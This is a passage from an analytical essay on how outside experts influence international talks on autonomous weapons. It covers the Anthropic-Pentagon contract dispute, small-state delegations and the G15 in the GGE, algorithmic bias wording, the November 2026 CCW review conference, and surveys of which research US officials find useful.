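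The United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China in the 1990s but only 3.7 times as much in 2015. In this account, the narrowing gap pushed the US government towards more control. The government then tried to build its own capacity, but the results disappointed officials, partly because companies could attract better staff. By the early 2020s AI was advancing quickly again, mostly in private firms, so the government depended on them more just as it wanted more control over them.

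The periods are less neat than they look in the table. Johansen and Kruck discuss Directive 3000.09 under the state's capacity-building of the mid to late 2010s, but the Pentagon issued it in 2012, when by their account it was leaving most rules to industry. The directive also binds the department more than its suppliers. Still, events soon tested a prediction of their theory, which they published in October 2025, around the time the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers began to argue about a contract.

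### Anthropic and the limits of a supplier's leverage

The supplier was Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the department's use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

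The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so under a contract for all lawful uses, only the department's own rules would have governed this use.

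In a memo on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The memo's section on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree.

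Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Within days the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly to address foreign sabotage.

The department's objection was partly about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable. Michael also warned that the company might disable or alter its model during a war, but the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had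 it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Ruling or filing |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation while it considers the case |
| 27 August | The district court in California rules for Anthropic on most claims and finds unlawful retaliation for its public criticism |
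| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In its April order, the D.C. Circuit appeals court stated that the company's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. In September it found "ample support" for the department's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to rehear it.

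Anthropic had some leverage before the dispute. The department accepted the company's two restrictions for months, gave it a top secret clearance and did not treat its terms as a security risk. A supplier can apparently set conditions on a weapon-related use while its customer wants the product and has no firm policy against such conditions.

That leverage was weak for two reasons. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. The department could also buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers' willingness to sell mattered more to the department. If every leading company had insisted on the same limits, the department would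 have had to accept them, force a company to supply it, or do without.

The dispute fits Johansen and Kruck's prediction of strict rules and penalties fairly well. Their theory also predicts that such control will deprive the state of some of the expertise it needs, and there are signs of that. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". By April government agencies were working with the company on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, but their interest did not restore the company's limit on autonomous weapons. The department also kept removing Anthropic's products from its own systems and planned to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

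Anthropic's technical judgement did not change the American position in Geneva either. In March 2026, the month of the designation, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in the GGE. A victory in the full appeals court would not necessarily restore the restriction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company but noted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so Anthropic would still need a customer willing to accept its terms.

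## Helping delegations that have few experts

Governments that take advice from councils, committees and companies have officials at home with time to read it. Many others rely on a single diplomat in Geneva, who covers several disarmament subjects and may get no technical help from the capital. Such a diplomat can benefit more from an outside expert than almost anyone else in the GGE, but is also easier for the expert to mislead.

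### Ten diplomats who work alone

For *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) interviewed ten diplomats from small states in the Global South between May and December 2023, each their country's only disarmament diplomat in Geneva. Four came from African states, three from Asian states, two from Latin American states and one from a Middle Eastern state. Bhila judged size mainly by military, economic and diplomatic resources, so one of the states had as many as 45 million people. The study also drew on Bhila's observation of GGE sessions from 2022 and on recordings of earlier sessions back to 2017.

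Most of these states had no policy on emerging technologies. An American delegate can rely on the Pentagon's directive, but a diplomat without a national policy has to judge what is useful at the time. When Bhila asked one delegate for a view during a session, the delegate replied, "we are waiting to see what our partners think about the issue", referring to China and Russia. States that depend on international law for their security tend to decide faster. Costa Rica, which has no army, is one of the most active states.

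Some delegations had little technical support. One diplomat said that many governments, with capitals 12 or 14 hours away by plane, could not send even one expert, while a large delegation might bring eight. Their diplomats therefore have to learn the subject alone and then persuade their ministries that it deserves attention. A delegate from a weapons-producing country once asked an interviewee which paragraph of the GGE's report the interviewee was responsible for, but the interviewee had to read the whole report. Diplomats also rotate between posts, so their successors may have to start again.

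A lone diplomat has to work fast, as the final session in 2026 showed. On the morning of Thursday 3 September, the chair circulated a new draft that changed about ten paragraphs and deleted one. According to a United Nations transcript, he asked for first reactions at 12:30 the same day. A large delegation could divide the paragraphs between its lawyer and its engineer, but a lone diplomat had to read them all and reach someone in the capital about any point their instructions did not cover.

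Governments also have to weigh autonomous weapons against other work. In three of the interviews, diplomats said their governments put "bread and butter" issues first. One said that their country's disarmament work focused on nuclear weapons and that even thinking about autonomous weapons was "far-fetched". Putting other issues first can be sensible. Another diplomat gave the example of Barbados, which concentrates on climate change and has real influence there. An expert who urges a small state to follow the GGE is in effect asking it to neglect something else.

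Small developing states also face pressure from larger powers, and some interviewees said these states sometimes avoid raising an issue about autonomous weapons in exchange for support in talks on trade and development. Bhila thinks that expertise matters more in the CCW than in forums that vote, but is also harder to provide. A government can vote on a General Assembly resolution without studying it closely, whereas a delegation to the GGE has to understand a paragraph well enough to argue about its wording.

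The ten diplomats came from states with at least one person to send. Bhila notes that 63 states in the Global South had not joined the CCW, and some have no mission in Geneva. Bhila is a member of Stop Killer Robots, according to the ICRC author profile *Ishmael Bhila*. Several diplomats described overwork independently, so this membership matters little for those accounts, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the study's claims that treaty supporters succeeded.

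### How the G15 pooled its knowledge

Small states already belonged to large blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, but these blocs helped little with drafting law. A diplomat told Bhila that whichever country chaired a bloc would take an old statement and change "a few things". The members disagreed too much about disarmament to say anything more specific.

In 2020 Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began writing papers and taking positions together. All three wanted a treaty and had diplomats who knew the subject, though they did not represent a regional bloc. Peru, El Salvador and Uruguay joined them, followed by Argentina, Ecuador, Palestine and Sierra Leone, and in 2021 the ten submitted a joint working paper on the elements of a legal framework. A roadmap towards a new protocol followed in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous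 Weapons Controls* reports that a group of mainly smaller Global South states then submitted a complete draft protocol in 2023. By January 2024 Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had also joined, and the group had become the G15.

Delegations save effort by working together, because analysing a paragraph takes about as long whether one country uses the analysis or fifteen do. The draft report of July 2026 had 22 substantive paragraphs, so fifteen diplomats who trusted one another could analyse one or two each, though each would still need their own capital's approval for a joint paper.

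Bhila credits the group with pushing the major powers to write their proposals as draft articles instead of general papers. One diplomat called the American-led draft articles of 2023 "the American way of extending their hand". The timing fits, since the group had published its roadmap the year before, but an anonymous diplomat from another country is a weak source on American motives. The articles also contained no new prohibitions, so at most the group changed the form of the American proposal.

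Bhila also says that the group shifted the discussion from humanitarian law towards ethics and argued for bringing "meaningful human control" into weapons law. The small states were spreading an idea from the campaigning organisation Article 36, which had introduced the phrase in 2013. They also had their own reason to adopt it, because they would have few defences against autonomous weapons.

Palestine's delegation consisted of one woman. She submitted a working paper, debated the United States in the meeting and spoke informally with American delegates. Another diplomat told Bhila that the Americans took Palestine "very seriously" because of the quality of its arguments. This is good evidence that one well-prepared person can get a major power's attention, but the American position did not move towards Palestine's.

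According to Bhila, small states gained influence by forming technical groups and by aligning with experts from outside government. Bhila documents the first method at length in the history of the G15 but says very little about the second. The study does not trace any briefing through to a statement or name an adviser whose draft a delegation used, so it cannot show how much of the G15's knowledge came from its own diplomats and how much from campaigners and academics.

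### Algorithmic bias, from research to the rolling text

There is a fuller record of one of the group's concerns, algorithmic bias. An algorithm is biased in this sense if its errors affect some groups of people more than others. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

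An average error rate can hide such a difference. Suppose that software mistakes civilians for fighters 1% of the time in one population and 10% of the time in another. If 90% of the test data come from the first population, the test will show an error rate of 1.9%. An army that uses the software where everyone belongs to the second population will get about five times that rate. States whose people rarely appear in the data are most at risk. The problem is most serious for weapons that target people, and much less serious for those that recognise only tanks or radars.

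In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the Red Cross mentioned built-in bias as one of several causes of unpredictability. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta recounts that a draft of the GGE's 2019 report said autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. By his account, no delegation objected in the meeting, but the paragraph was gone by evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but it was not restored.

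The future members of the G15 addressed bias in their 2021 paper. On 17 May 2023, when the GGE was discussing a draft that mentioned only "unintended bias", the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted to add ethnicity, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them, and Mexico also asked for measures to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. Neither the next day's draft nor the final report mentioned race.

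| Text | What it said about bias |
|---|---|
| Joint paper by ten states, 2021 | Data sets can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias |
| Draft "Protocol VI" by members of the group | Each party must ensure that weapons do not rely on such data sets |
| GGE report, 2023 | Measures to reduce unintended bias in AI and automation bias in operators, their tendency to trust the machine too much |
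| Rolling text, December 2025 | States should prevent and mitigate both kinds "as much as possible", including bias in data sets |

In March 2024 the GGE held what Bode (2024) called its most substantive discussion of bias so far. Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama had submitted a working paper on the subject. Bode argued that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical fixes would not be enough. But according to the InterAgency Institute, that year's sessions deadlocked on bias, among other subjects.

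The GGE on LAWS rolling text of September 2024 covered bias in data sets and automation bias. Colijn and Podar (2024), in *The issue of bias*, a paper for the youth organisation Encode Justice, objected that these two did not cover every kind of bias. Software can also go wrong because an army uses it somewhere its designers never considered. By December 2025 the text was slightly broader and treated data sets as one example of unintended bias, not the only one. It also used the verb "prevent", which Mexico had wanted in 2023. But it did not mention race or gender, and the terms "should" and "as much as possible" left governments a great deal of discretion.

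Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegations at the last session to keep the references to bias. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias that the draft of 3 September had kept. But the next day, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text created no new obligations. That statement covered these safeguards too, so even a government that accepts wording on bias may regard it as advice.

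The small states kept the subject on the agenda and probably helped to get it into the text, though Canada had been raising it since 2019 and campaigners had pressed for it too. The link to the research is partly a guess. The ten states named race and gender, much the same categories that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, but by 2021 bias in AI was a familiar subject, and the states could have learned about it from many sources.

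Their most specific demand, to name the groups at risk, failed repeatedly. The law already protects all civilians, whatever their race or gender, so an opponent could argue that naming groups is unnecessary. But the law does not specify that engineers should test the software separately on each population. Without those tests, the average error rate can look acceptable even if the software makes many more errors on one group.

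### What outsiders supply

Outside organisations offer small delegations several kinds of help, the simplest of which is a briefing note. Before the March 2025 session, Article 36 (2025) told delegates that it thought the rolling text lacked a clear requirement that users understand a weapon and its likely effects. It also thought the text did not properly address weapons that target people, including the risk of discrimination through biased design. A diplomat with no legal adviser could raise both points in the meeting without further preparation.

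Other organisations supply the wording itself. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two provisions, to be inserted as paragraphs 35 bis and 36(b) bis. The first would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the landmine treaty. A delegate who supported the idea only had to read out the text. Outside organisations can also submit papers themselves, but they still need delegations to take up their wording. UNODA lists five working papers for 2026, two of them from the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association.

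Training is available in the building where delegates meet. During the last session, UNIDIR held four workshops on hypothetical attacks and the legal questions they raise. Each ran from 8:30 to 10:00, so a lone diplomat could attend before the day's main business. Academics also bring research to the meeting. In a statement to the GGE, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) cited findings that people defer more to machines as the machines become more autonomous. It warned that governments might settle for "nominal human control".

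The cost of travel is a more basic obstacle. Since 2006, a CCW sponsorship programme funded by voluntary contributions has brought some delegates from poorer countries to its meetings. Campaigners also struggle to pay for travel. In *Talking to the Future*, Barnard (2026) describes delivering a campaign statement on algorithmic and automation bias in March 2026. A university scholarship paid for the trip, and without it the campaign would have had no youth representative there for the whole week. Which outsiders a small delegation meets therefore depends partly on who can pay to come and on whether governments let observers speak, which some delegations dispute.

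Regional conferences reach governments that are rarely in Geneva. An observer at the GGE's May 2023 session saw only five African delegations and heard statements from only two, Algeria and South Africa. In February 2023, Costa Rica held a conference for Latin American and Caribbean states, where governments, including some that had not been active in the CCW, called for a binding treaty. Caribbean states met separately in September. The Philippines held a conference for Asia and the Pacific in December, and Sierra Leone held one for West Africa in April 2024. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone all belonged to the G15.

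These conferences can also fill the gap in national policy that Bhila's interviewees described. The Caribbean declaration said that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination by race, gender, religion or age, among other things. A Caribbean diplomat who later raised algorithmic bias could tell officials at home that their government had already joined a statement on the subject.

### Whose position is it?

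A diplomat can get into trouble without that kind of approval. Bhila reports that when an African diplomat in New York pushed the subject of gender inequality in disarmament, officials in the capital called with a strong warning about introducing concepts they had not discussed. The case did not involve autonomous weapons, and Bhila does not say that an outsider had suggested the subject. But the same could happen to a delegate who reads out an adviser's paragraph because it seems sensible. The adviser would lose very little, while the delegate might lose the ministry's trust and with it the freedom to speak on the next point.

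A small mission may also adopt an outsider's priorities without noticing. Bhila cites earlier research that countries with few diplomats abroad are more open to having outsiders capture their foreign policy. Outsiders often combine practical help and their own agenda in one document. A briefing from Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave delegations a timetable and the procedures for the rest of the year, and also presented the November conference as the time to move to negotiations. Governments do this too. Canada's defence department co-hosted a SIPRI briefing on buying military AI during the March 2026 session.

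Similar positions alone do not prove that campaigners have captured a delegation. Costa Rica would have reason to want strict rules even without campaigners, and the Palestinian delegate could defend her arguments against American lawyers. It would be more worrying if a delegate could not explain a proposal when another delegation questioned it, or if officials in the capital had never heard of it.

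The outside pressure that Bhila documents came from powerful governments, which could withhold support on trade and development, and campaign groups have no comparable leverage. A small state that refused all outside advice might not become more independent, since it could end up saying nothing or waiting to hear from China and Russia. For most such states, taking part with outside help is probably better than staying away, if the subject matters enough to them to justify the diplomat's time.

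Ensuring that these delegations hear a range of advice is harder. Most outside advisers in Geneva either favour a treaty or take no position on one, and small states seldom have their own defence engineers to consult. The argument that autonomy can spare civilians is therefore likely to reach a lone diplomat mainly through the United States and its allies, the delegations that diplomat has most reason to suspect of self-interest.

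## Where expert advice stops having an effect

By 2026 outside experts had reached a large share of the delegations in Geneva, through campaigns, research institutes, the Red Cross or corridor conversations. That November the parties to the CCW still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Part of the reason is what officials consider when they choose a position, a question SIPRI had put to them a year earlier.

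### What officials say they weigh

Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials and people from non-governmental organisations for their September 2025 study. They identified eight factors from the interviews and published documents. They say that "some" or "many" interviewees held a view, without giving names or numbers, so the study shows the range of opinions better than it shows how common each one is.

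| Factor | What officials ask |
|---|---|
| Scope | How many issues would a rule cover, in how much detail, and how much would it forbid? |
| Impact | Would it change what armed forces do? |
| Timing | Do we understand the technology and its likely uses well enough yet? |
| Coherence | Would it duplicate or contradict work in other forums? |
| Size of the step | Is a modest result worth having as a stage towards a better one? |
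| Context | How dangerous is our region, and what do parliament and the other ministries want? |
| Legitimacy | Does the forum have enough members, authority and specialised knowledge? |
| Participation | Who would support the result, and would they include the major military powers? |

Expert advice is not one of the eight, but the interviews were about reasons, and officials seldom give "an expert told us" as a reason. An official who has read that recognition software fails in bad weather will probably describe a worry about impact or scope without saying where it came from. Advice can therefore still have an effect, provided it bears on a question officials are already asking.

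The timing of a treaty is perhaps the question most open to expert advice. Some interviewees feared that a treaty agreed too soon would miss the most common uses of autonomous weapons. For instance, armed forces might use them more for close-in weapon support than for attacking people. An engineer or a former officer could help a ministry judge whether that is likely, but the forecast would not settle the policy. A government that expects few autonomous weapons to target people could conclude that the Red Cross's proposed ban on those that do is unnecessary, or that it would restrict armed forces very little.

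Other interviewees thought governments would agree on new norms only after a clear, high-profile humanitarian disaster involving autonomous weapons. Their example was Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, which helped bring about a treaty two years later. If they are right, experts can prepare a text before such a disaster but cannot get governments to agree to it any sooner.

Experts have even less influence when officials are concerned about which states would join a treaty. Many interviewees considered it essential to have the support of the states most likely to acquire the weapons, and China, India, Russia and the United States were mentioned. An official who believes this may accept every argument for a treaty and still not press for one that those four would ignore. Some interviewees objected to giving these states so much weight, partly because they thought they had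 a poor record of complying with humanitarian law.

The study mentions expertise only as a source of legitimacy. Interviewees valued the GGE partly for its specialised knowledge, which outsiders helped build by briefing it for a decade. This legitimacy is a drawback for experts who want a treaty, because it gives governments a reason to stay in a forum where any one of them can block a treaty.

Blanchard and Goussac concluded that governments had a fair amount of common ground and that the talks lacked political will and leadership. If they are right, more research would not have done much to move the talks forward. But governments may have agreed on less than the study suggests. Although they broadly accepted the two-tier approach, a year later they were still arguing over whether control had to be human.

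### Foreign ministries and defence ministries

Rivalry inside governments is part of the context, as foreign ministries tend to stress humanitarian risk and defence ministries military usefulness. According to the study, one practical reason for defence ministries' reservations is that they may expect new rules to be hard to implement at home. For example, a limit on how long a weapon may search could require new software, new training and new orders for equipment already in service.

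The ministries also have different responsibilities. Disarmament officials work on treaties and are in regular contact with the Red Cross and campaigners. Defence officials have to explain why soldiers lacked a weapon that the enemy had, if that happens. Both may read the same report on unreliable target recognition, but disarmament officials may see a reason for a prohibition, while defence officials see a reason for more testing.

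New Zealand, where the foreign ministry led, and the United States, where the Pentagon wrote much of the policy, both fit the pattern. But the choice of ministry may reflect what the government already wanted, since a government with large weapons programmes has good reason to let its defence ministry lead. Giving the State Department sole charge would probably not turn the American position into New Zealand's. The study may also reflect the foreign ministries' view of their colleagues, because the people who take part in these talks are mostly diplomats.

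The rivalry between foreign and defence ministries limits what an outsider can achieve by giving humanitarian evidence to the foreign ministry. The evidence may be new to its officials, but it mostly strengthens an argument they were already making to the defence ministry. If they lose that argument, the government's public position stays the same, and nobody outside the government will know that the advice was any use.

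### Six governments leave the landmine treaty

Several interviewees said polarisation and worsening regional security were making it harder to win support for restraint. Their governments see autonomous weapons as part of the answer to these dangers, and some do not want to accept limits that a present or future enemy would reject.

Blanchard and Goussac compare this with what happened to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty, and Ukraine announced that it would suspend its participation. All six cited security, and all six border Russia, which never joined. Lithuania had already decided in 2024 to leave the treaty on cluster munitions.

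The evidence of what mines do to civilians was as strong in 2025 as in 1997, and the six governments could leave the Mine Ban Treaty without disputing any of it. They left because they now judged Russia more dangerous. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes better evidence will persuade governments that feel threatened to limit autonomous weapons, which have far fewer documented victims than mines.

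More than 150 states stayed in the treaty, and those that left had to announce the decision and defend it in public, so the withdrawals do not show that the treaty was useless. They could have abandoned a voluntary guideline much more quietly. In November 2026, governments had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which would also be harder to abandon quietly than voluntary ones.

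### What governments wanted from the review conference

In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to strengthen the GGE's rolling text, reaffirm at the General Assembly that negotiations were urgent, and launch them at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. It also told the GGE that it considered the draft report a strong and sufficient basis for a binding instrument. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General renewed their 2023 joint appeal and called the conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

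The first request failed in September, when the GGE weakened the text. On the last day of that session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition made any agreement doubtful.

The second request had more success. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

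An "instrument" can be non-binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" such an instrument. Even by that looser definition, at least 65 governments that voted yes in October were not on the campaign's list. The campaign had counted 76 supporters in September, but the increase may partly reflect a different way of counting.

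Governments came to the conference wanting quite different things.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate | 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 |
| A dozen states | A binding protocol within a year |
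| The United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Continued discussion, since existing law already covers the weapons |

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Three of the seven states behind the cross-regional proposal belong to the European Union. Norway, which is not an EU member, asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations. Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

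Schialer's draft was already a compromise, because it gave negotiators a year longer than the seven had proposed. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified.

### When observers may speak

Before delegates could discuss any of this, Russia challenged observers' right to speak during the debate. The dispute began on 12 and 13 November at two annual CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war. Both ended without adopting an agenda (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

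Russia set three conditions for letting the meetings go ahead: observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, they would speak in a "non-politicised" way, and the whole segment would stop if any state party complained that an observer had broken these terms.

Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland, then holding the presidency of the EU's Council, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany objected that one delegation would take over the meeting president's powers. The United States agreed with Russia about the treaty but opposed Russia on this point, as did Britain and Panama.

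Russia's conditions would have harmed other observers more than the EU. All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and could have made the same points themselves, while the Red Cross, campaigners and academics have no seat of their own. A state could have used one remark about Ukraine to silence a Red Cross lawyer who was next to speak. A slot at the end of the day would also have come after delegations had debated a paragraph, when advice on its wording is least useful.

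The review conference opened on Monday 16 November with the same dispute, which disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Governments eventually discussed the mandate, but they settled much of the wording in private, so outsiders had little chance to comment on it, regardless of the rule on speaking.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

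*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed talks. Løvold wanted a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the hallways, but news agencies and the final document confirm how the week ended. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. Over the last two days, that majority gave up one term after another.

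| When | What the draft mandate said |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without it |
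| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a tactic, since a negotiator who claims to have no room to compromise can pressure others into making concessions. Whether or not the claim was true, no argument made in Geneva that night could have changed Russia's position.

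The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol or in a non-binding form, and the parties will again decide by consensus. This mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument.

Opinions of the result differed about as much as the proposals had. Julien Thöni, the presiding Swiss ambassador, defended it as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, also called it an achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said, "Diplomats are very slow." Both camps could probably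 accept the description in the title of Ziegler's (2026) article, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate outside the CCW. Before the conference opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross had urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like the ones that produced the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Most of SIPRI's interviewees had thought such a process unlikely or undesirable until governments had exhausted every option within the UN. Some regretted how quickly supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had gone ahead without the nuclear powers. The new mandate makes it easy to argue that the UN option is still open until the end of 2028, which may suit governments that oppose a treaty better than a complete breakdown of the talks would have.

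### Persuaded, or with little to lose

The result may mean that experts persuaded most governments but not the decisive ones. The wide support for negotiations fits this reading, as does the refusal of Russia and the United States to join it. This reading also explains why persuading another dozen governments would have made so little difference. Suppose each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a treaty mandate. All of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). If instead 127 were certain to accept and the last had a 5% chance, the mandate would pass 5% of the time, and further work to persuade the 127 would not help.

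A more sceptical reading is that the supportive governments had little to lose. Costa Rica has no army to restrict, and better-armed supporters such as New Zealand and the Netherlands have kept their automatic ship's guns. On this view, experts were persuading governments that were already willing, and the landmine withdrawals show that governments can abandon a weapons treaty when it starts to require sacrifices.

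The sceptical reading explains which governments support a treaty better than it explains when they began to support it. Costa Rica would have given up as little under a ban in 2005 as in 2015, but governments were not debating one in 2005. Scientists and campaigners had to raise the subject first, and others then supplied definitions and draft rules that a small foreign ministry could not easily have written. Having little to give up made it easy for these governments to agree once somebody had asked them.

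What a government stands to lose from new rules does not always predict its position either. Pakistan has a large army and a rival, India, that resists such rules, yet it supports them and told the conference that the CCW's credibility depended on this one decision. A treaty that bound India too might be in Pakistan's interest, though, so its support is also not clear evidence that experts persuaded it. The best evidence would be a government giving up a weapon it wanted after hearing the experts' case, and none of the supporters has clearly done that.

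On the last night of the November talks in Geneva, the states that wanted a treaty accepted a mandate with no specified outcome. The campaign, whose members were the outsiders who had worked longest for a treaty, had told states to reject such a mandate. But the GGE's old mandate was about to expire, and a refusal might have left them with no talks at all. Blanchard and Goussac had found the same division among their interviewees. Some thought any result was better than none, while others feared that governments with modest ambitions would cite a weak result as proof that they had done their duty.

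Experts such as Scharre and Horowitz helped write US policy, and much of the advice US officials heard did not favour a treaty, so it is too simple to say that experts failed to influence the United States. There is little public evidence of what Russian experts told their government or whether anyone listened.

### Effects that do not need a treaty

Some of SIPRI's interviewees said the GGE talks were already affecting national positions on developing, buying and using autonomous weapons, and were producing some shared understanding of how humanitarian law applies to them. They thought that judging the GGE only by whether it produces a treaty overlooks these effects. If they are right, experts who brief the GGE may influence weapons policy even in years when the group agrees on nothing, because a defence ministry can tighten its own rules without the agreement of 127 other governments.

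The talks may plausibly affect what armed forces do, but the evidence is thin. The interviewees speak only of national positions, and Blanchard and Goussac add only that the effect "presumably" extends to military practice. They name no weapon that a government cancelled, changed or tested differently because of the talks. People who have spent years in a negotiation also have an interest in believing it matters. A legal adviser's note that cites a GGE paper and adds a time limit to a weapon's rules of use would be much better evidence, but armed forces rarely publish such notes.

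Expert advice may also have the least effect on the governments where it matters most. A ministry that takes the GGE seriously enough to change its weapons policy probably belongs to a government that already favours restraint. At the review conference, Russia cited its own 2024 working paper, which argues that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. A defence ministry that starts from that position can attend every briefing without finding anything that obliges it to change a weapon.

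## What AI safety researchers can do to inform security policy

AI safety researchers can find officials who have a decision to make and give them something they can use before the deadline, though they cannot remove Russia's veto or make a threatened government feel safe. In several surveys, American officials have reported what kinds of research they use, and an experiment with Brazilian mayors tested whether hearing about research changes what a government does.

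### What American officials say they use

Avey and Desch (*2011 Policymaker Survey*, 2013) tried to reach 915 people who had held senior national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, and 234 replied. TRIP, a research project, ran a second survey in 2017–18, and 625 officials who had worked on security, trade or development replied. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the second survey, and TRIP (2018) published the figures. The table gives the percentage of officials who called each kind of research "very useful".

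| Kind of research | 2011 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66 | 48 |
| Contemporary case studies | 60 | 53 |
| Historical case studies | 54 | 40 |
| Policy analysis | 53 | 64 |
| Quantitative analysis | 18 | 36 |
| Theoretical analysis | 5 | 7 |
| Formal models | 4 | 10 |

Quantitative analysis may have done better in the second survey only because trade and development officials took part. In any case, officials saw bigger obstacles than numbers. When TRIP asked what stopped their colleagues from using academic work, 56% said lack of time was a very significant obstacle, 45% said this about work being too abstract, 35% about it coming too late, and only 11% about it being too quantitative. One official in the first survey, asked to name research that was no use to policymakers, wrote "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages."

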